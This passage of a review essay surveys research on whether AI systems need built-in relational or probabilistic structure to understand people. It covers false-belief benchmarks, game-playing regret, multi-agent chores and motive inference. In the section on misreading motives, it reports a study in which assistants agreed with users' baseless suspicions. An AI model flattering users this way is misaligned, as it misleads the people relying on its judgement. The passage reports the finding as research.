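All these studies compare answers or patterns, and a model can match a pattern without working as the brain does. For example, Ying and colleagues plan to train a fast network on SIMPLE's conclusions, a shortcut that Lake and colleagues suggested for slow inference in general. The network would make fast, visual judgements, but its answers would come from a theory of agents with goals. People could have learned in a similar way over years of watching others, so inference about minds may have shaped even their fast judgements.

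Neither model is a pure version of the account it represents, either. SIMPLE uses quick visual cues for its initial guesses, and it explicitly represents relationships as a number for how much one agent wants to help or hinder the other. SocialGNN depends on which edges its designers choose. Edges based on contact work well in PHASE, where agents push and carry things, but they don't connect agents in a chase who never touch. In the YouTube videos, the useful edges were gaze directions marked by human annotators. A person can tell which of these cues matters in a new scene, but none of the models explains how.

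These comparisons include only a few graph networks and two inverse planning models, SIMPLE and its version without physics, so a result for SocialGNN or SIMPLE may not hold for other models of the same kind. Malik and her co-authors suggest building a hybrid in which the relational network's output serves as the prior for inverse planning, or in which the two repeatedly correct each other. In the tug-of-war, a network supplying the prior would quickly classify the agents as probably cooperating, and a few simulations would then show that partners would not pull in opposite directions. If such a hybrid explained what SocialGNN and SIMPLE now explain separately, and did so on new videos, the case that people use both relations and inference about minds would be much stronger.

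## Do learned systems need built-in structure to understand people reliably?

A machine might understand people reliably without working like a human brain. "Reliably" means that its answers stay sensible when the wording or setting changes, and that it acts on what it infers. Critics of general-purpose learning have found many tests on which language models fail in one of these ways, and some conclude that the models' design lacks something.

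A model can fail a test of social understanding for several reasons. It may have lost track of who is where and who has seen what, in which case an explicit relational representation should help. It may have the facts right but reason badly from them, in which case probabilistic inference should help. Better training might fix either problem without changing the model's design. The test may also be flawed.

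### Small changes to a familiar story

According to *ToMBench* (2024), a collection of theory-of-mind tests, researchers found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did remarkably well on false-belief stories, which suggested that theory of mind might have emerged on its own. The psychologist Tomer Ullman replied that year with slightly altered stories. In one standard story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and someone who can't see inside reads the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person should believe it contains popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered "chocolate".

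Natalie Shapira and colleagues compared language models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture. A model that has read many false-belief stories may have learned only that the character is usually wrong. That rule works in every standard version of the story and fails whenever the character can see the truth. *FANToM* (2023) notes that worked examples and step-by-step prompts improved the early scores. Part of the problem was therefore how researchers asked the questions.

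Newer models do better, but the evidence on altered stories is mixed. The models that Strachan and colleagues tested in 2024 still failed some alterations, and so did people. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models now often pass short Sally-Anne stories but still do worse than people on longer and more complicated ones. Passing Ullman's own stories would be weak evidence in favour of today's models, because the stories have been public since 2023 and are probably in the models' training data.

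Networks that learn from behaviour raise the same doubt. *Mind the gap* (Aru, Labash and colleagues, 2022) lists shortcuts that networks could use to solve well-known tasks. For example, the network that learned to avoid food that a dominant rival could see could have relied on the rival's position and the direction it faced, without representing what the rival saw. The paper does not show that any network used these shortcuts.

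Aru and colleagues also explain why the same test can mean different things for a child and a network. Children do not learn about minds by practising the Sally-Anne test, so passing it is evidence of something they learned elsewhere. A network trained on the test, or on thousands of similar stories, may have learned only the test. Aru and colleagues therefore recommend richer environments in which agents have many different reasons to understand one another. They add that this may not be enough, since infants may also rely on the inborn biases that Aru and Vicente described in 2018.

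### Predicting a partner and playing well

Riemer and colleagues call most theory-of-mind tests for language models broken because they measure only literal theory of mind. When a person can predict a partner's move, testers can assume that the person will use the prediction. Language models do not always reason so consistently, so Riemer and colleagues measure functional theory of mind separately. Their measure is regret, the reward that a player missed by not making the best replies:

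regret = Σ (reward from the best reply − reward received)

Regret is summed over all the rounds. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against a partner who always plays rock, someone who plays paper for 100 rounds scores 100 points. Someone who mixes the three moves evenly wins, draws and loses about 33 rounds each and scores about 0, so their regret is about 1 point per round.

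The table shows results against partners who always repeat one move. The third column gives the regret each player would have had by always making the best reply to its own prediction.

| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round, using its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counting program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| LLAMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
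| DeepSeek-R1, distilled, 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

LLAMA-2 almost always predicted its opponent's move correctly but played as if it hadn't. An even mix of moves is the equilibrium of this game because no opponent can exploit it, and some researchers think AI systems should aim for equilibrium play. Riemer and colleagues reply that such play protects against the strongest possible opponent but misses the chance to adapt to the partners a system actually meets, many of whom will be people.

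Better inference about the partner would not have fixed this. When Riemer and colleagues gave a later model, LLAMA-3 70B, the partner's actual next move, it still failed to turn that information into a good move of its own. Its regret was 0.24 per round, about three times that of the counting program.

By contrast, the DeepSeek model, which had learned to reason at length before answering, played slightly better than the counting program although its stated predictions were often wrong. A test that only asked it questions would therefore have underrated it. It still struggled with a partner who copied its previous move. A player can win against this partner by always playing whatever beats their own last move (rock, paper, scissors, rock). The model's regret against this partner was 0.91 per round, compared with 0.22 for the counting program.

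Riemer and colleagues do not think functional theory of mind requires an explicit model of the partner's mind, because a system can also learn good replies directly. Their test therefore favors neither approach, and it is relevant in practice. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, AI agents negotiating for a user usually completed the task but often accepted a poor deal or an inconvenient meeting time. Telling them to act in the user's best interest helped, but not enough.

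### Acting on what others know

Two studies from 2026 compare answering and acting on the same tasks, with different results. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the Sally-Anne test. The model has to give Sally a belief by moving people and objects between rooms, rather than say what she believes. To make her believe wrongly that the marble is in the basket, it can let her watch the marble go in, send her out and then move the marble.

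Slater and colleagues set each of 120 goals in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception, to make 600 tasks. Some goals involved beliefs about beliefs, and some combined two or three requirements. The researchers tested six models and 40 people, with each person doing 15 tasks. Every task also had a version in which the model read a finished story and answered questions about it.

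Most models did worse when they had to act than when they answered questions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success on false-belief tasks were about an eighth of the odds on the matching questions. If it had answered 90% of the questions correctly, it would have completed only about 53% of the tasks. GPT-5 showed no reliable difference between the two. It succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants, although the humans' results varied less across settings. The participants had to pass two easy tasks to take part, so they may have been better than average at these tasks.

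*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. The researchers put teams of language-model agents, usually two or three, in a simulated house to do chores such as placing a picture frame on a particular cabinet. Each agent knew some private facts, could not enter certain rooms and could send only a few messages. At the end, the researchers also asked agents what their teammates knew. They tested seven models, including Gemini Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, three times on each task. The table gives averages over the seven models.

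| Result | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Team completed the task, average per run | 19% | 5% |
| Team completed the task in all three runs | 6% | 0% |
| Questions about teammates' knowledge, average per run | 19% | 45% |

Juneja and colleagues stress the gap between 0% and 45% on the hard tasks, but 5% and 45% is a fairer comparison because both figures count single runs. That gap is still large, but there is no such gap on the standard tasks, where the two best teams completed more tasks than they answered questions about.

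The way the researchers produced the tasks probably explains part of the gap between the chores and the questions. A program wrote new tasks using old ones as examples, and for the hard set, nine in ten of those examples were tasks that current models had failed. The usual procedure also kept a new task only if the target model failed it and then succeeded once every agent knew all the private facts. This is a good way to show that the agents could handle the physical work, but it selects for failure at the chores and not at the questions. Juneja and colleagues give no human scores, so it is unclear how a team of people with one message each would do.

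### Losing track of who knows what

Juneja and colleagues read 40 of the failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In one, only agent 0 knows that the picture frame belongs on cabinet 43, but it spends 15 turns on its own chores before telling anyone. By then agent 1 has guessed cabinet 40, and agent 2 has put the frame there and has no messages left to sort out the mistake.

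Yi and colleagues tested how much of the difficulty of standard tests comes from this kind of record-keeping. In their system, GPT-4o turns a story into a list of starting facts and events. A program then goes through the events one by one, using seven hand-written types of action such as "open", "grab" and "tell". After each event it records where everything is, who has seen it and who has heard what. GPT-4o reads this record and answers the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

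| Method | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reasoning step by step | 61.4 | 41.8 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4o with a list of events | 77.4 | 79.6 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o with the program's full record | 88.3 | 88.8 | 80.0 |
| People | 82.5 | 93.5 | 87.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, gained about as much, from 69.4% to 90.9% on MMToM-QA. The system makes only three requests per question and calculates no probabilities, yet it scored higher than AutoToM on the two tests used for both. The improvement came from a reliable list of facts such as "Mary is in the bathroom" and "Mary has seen the crisps", which are relations in Battaglia and colleagues' sense.

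This is some of the best evidence that language models benefit from explicit relational structure. Yi and colleagues also read it as a criticism of the tests, which they think mainly measure how well a model parses a story and keeps records. That criticism goes a little too far, since knowing who has seen what is a large part of understanding people. But a high score on such a test is weaker evidence of reasoning from beliefs than the test's designers intended.

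Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, found similar confusion in a game that needs almost no record-keeping. Two players see the same four words and have to pick the same one without communicating. The word that each expects the other to choose is called a Schelling point. In an invented example, one player is a nurse, the other is a pilot, and the words are "syringe", "runway", "uniform" and "house". The best choice depends on what the players know:

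- If each knows the other's job, they should choose "uniform", which suits both.
- If only the nurse knows the other's job, both should choose "runway". The pilot cannot aim for a word that suits a partner of unknown profession, and the nurse should realise this.
- If neither knows the other's job, they should choose "house", which has nothing to do with either.

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two conditions. Most of the other models did so in fewer than half of the games in the first condition and about 20% to 30% in the second, where the better-informed player usually made the mistake by failing to account for how little its partner knew. When neither player knew the other's job, most models almost always failed unless the prompt told them to think about their partner's knowledge, and even Gemini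 3.1 Pro struggled without that instruction.

These results fit general-purpose learning better than they first appear to. The model that did best has no reported special part for tracking knowledge, and most of the weaker ones were small, with 1 to 31 billion parameters. The test also has flaws. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scenarios, which may have helped it spot the intended words. The expected answers come from the researchers' own reasoning about rational play, but a player could sensibly choose differently. For example, a pilot who knows nothing about her partner might notice the word "syringe", suspect that the partner is a nurse, and choose "uniform".

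### Misreading motives

Yi and colleagues examined 40 questions that their full system got wrong, and in 27 of them the record was correct but the reasoning from it was not. In one story, Karen opens a microwave, sees crisps and leaves them there, and GPT-4o concludes that she was looking for crisps. This is the same kind of question as the one about Mary and the cabinet, where inverse planning did much better than a language model alone. Here the system does seem to lack inference about goals, though only a small share of all the answers contained such errors.

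Motives are much harder to infer when the evidence comes from someone with a stake in the events. *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants*, a November 2026 post from Google Research, describes a simulation in which one character has a hidden motive and interacts with others, including one who represents the user. The user's character then tells an AI assistant what happened, and the assistant has to infer the motive. The researchers set the motive in advance, so they can check the answer.

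凤凰网科技's *AI越聊越懂你，还是越聊越迎合你？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that the 12 models tested judged motives much more accurately when they could see the whole interaction than when they had only the user's account. A biased account made them less accurate, and some agreed with baseless suspicions. Longer conversations did not reliably help, because the models tended to stay consistent with what they had already said. They also often needed more detail than people did.

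A Bayesian model shows how the assistant should interpret a user's complaint that a colleague is hostile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one colleague in five is hostile and that users complain about 90% of hostile colleagues. Level-headed users also complain about 10% of helpful colleagues, and insecure users about 60%. A complaint should then raise the probability of hostility from 20% to about 69% if the user is level-headed, but only to about 27% if the user is insecure. An assistant that takes every account at face value in effect assumes that all users are level-headed.

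Probabilistic models do both kinds of inference well. But the failures do not show that a machine needs an explicit probabilistic model, since with enough examples it might learn to discount an unreliable account. Google is already using the simulations to guide the development of its own models, and that work may show whether training is enough.

### What more training can do

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, directly on games in which players have to talk to teammates and work out who has which hidden role. They trained it first on examples and then by rewarding wins. The rules determine who wins, so training does not need a second model to judge the quality of a conversation.

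Training raised the model's win rate against Gemma-3-27B, a much larger model, from 33% to 81% on the three games it practised and from 39% to 54% on three new games. Prompting alone added only about 6 percentage points. The gains held for versions with 1.7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The network's design did not change, so this is good evidence that much of the failure came from a lack of training. The smaller gain on new games suggests that much of what the model learned was specific to the games or to its opponent, which is consistent with the shortcut objection.

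Other methods have transferred less well. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, took four methods that raise scores on standard theory-of-mind tests and applied them to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. Two were prompts that tell the model to consider the other person's perspective or future needs, and two trained the model further. They then measured how well the models helped simulated users with mathematics, physics, coding and editing. No method produced a statistically significant improvement. On one set of these tasks, GPT-4o scored 83.2% before the methods were applied and at most 83.4% afterwards.

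The methods improved GPT-4o's scores for emotional support, but both kinds of further training lowered Llama's scores for safety and ethics. Gong and colleagues also asked 100 people to choose between replies in conversations about problems such as a job crisis, and found that the improvements were often too subtle for users to notice.

Better theory of mind unsurprisingly does little for physics questions, where the model's knowledge of physics probably matters more. The weak effect on users is more worrying for developers who rely on story tests to measure progress. We cannot tell from either result whether a designed component would have done better, because Gong and colleagues deliberately excluded methods that add one.

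### Would a designed model pass the same tests?

A language model's failure is evidence for built-in structure only if a system with that structure would succeed at the same task. Few of these studies make that comparison. The clearest successes for designed models come from settings with few possibilities.

One example is Avalon, a game in which some players secretly work against the rest. With five players, two of them are traitors, so there are only ten possible pairs, and a program can update the probability of each after every vote. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues built a system in which a structured probabilistic model tracks these probabilities and a language model handles the conversation. The largest reasoning models also played well on their own, but they needed a great deal of computation, and smaller versions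 did much worse. The paper reports that the combined system could compete with much larger models in games between AI agents.

In a real dispute between colleagues, a system would have to come up with the possible explanations itself, rather than choose from a list of ten. When Yi and colleagues had GPT-4o invent its own set of actions instead of using the seven prepared ones, scores fell by 10 to 13 percentage points. They were still far above those for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which is encouraging for systems that build a model on demand. But the stories in these tests consist mostly of people moving things and talking, so the right actions were fairly easy to guess.

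Planning in the simulated house is also a problem. Juneja and colleagues confirmed that a task had a solution by using a planning program that could see every agent's private facts. An agent inside the house would have to plan without seeing the others' facts, and exact planning of that kind quickly becomes intractable. A probabilistic model might still choose whom to tell first better than the language models did, but nobody has tried one there. Simpler remedies may also exist. When the private facts included instructions on how to coordinate, the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%.

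The user's complaint about a colleague is probably the hardest case for a designed model. Bayes' rule can be used to discount a biased account, but someone has to supply the possible motives and estimate how biased the user is. If a language model does this, its mistakes carry over to the combined system, as happened when AutoToM was given the case of Kofi's soup, though users could at least see and correct those mistakes.

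### People fail too, and models change

Supporters of general-purpose learning have two replies to these failures. The first is that people also fail, and if their errors do not show that they lack theory of mind, similar errors cannot show that machines lack it. Besides the altered stories, Aru and colleagues point out that adults who are busy with another task fall back on habits and general knowledge when they think about other minds. Juneja and colleagues cite an experiment in which adults who had full information about a partner's point of view still interpreted things from their own. In Slater and colleagues' study, people did worse than GPT-5.

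This reply is fair, but it covers only tests that people have taken. A machine may also fail on tasks that people rarely get wrong. For example, almost anyone would beat an opponent who always plays rock, and few people would forget that a bag is transparent.

The second reply is that the failures of one generation of models often disappear in the next. The reasoning model solved the repeated-rock problem that LLAMA-2 had failed, and GPT-5 closed the gap between answering and acting that Claude Sonnet 4.5 still showed. No one reported adding a component for beliefs to either model. If this continues, built-in structure may save computation or make decisions easier to check, but it will not be necessary.

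Progress on the standard tests is less steady than this suggests. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 11,117 questions from nine collections. A 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 71.6%, and GPT-5.6-Luna, from 2026, scored 70.9%. Most of the models were small or old, and they had to choose from fixed answers, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest models perform when they can reason at length. The newer model did better on long chains of beliefs, scoring 64.9% compared with 55.8%. On SimpleToM, which tests whether a model can use a character's mental state to predict and judge behaviour, the newer model scored 49.7% with two options per question, no better than guessing.

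Scores may also be flat because the tests no longer measure improvement. Chung and colleagues had to remove 50 questions because the stories left out an event that the official answer depended on, and the earlier study of answer keys found that people often disagree with them. A model that understands people better will not score higher on a question whose official answer is wrong.

Juneja and colleagues try to keep their test hard for improving models by continually generating new tasks from current models' mistakes. This keeps the test useful, but it also means that any system will fail some of the tasks, whatever its design. Researchers could run the same procedure on a designed probabilistic model, searching for scenes that its list of goals or actions leaves out. If the language model failed more often than the probabilistic model, or in worse ways, on scenes that people handle easily,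 that would be much stronger evidence for built-in structure than the language model's low score alone.
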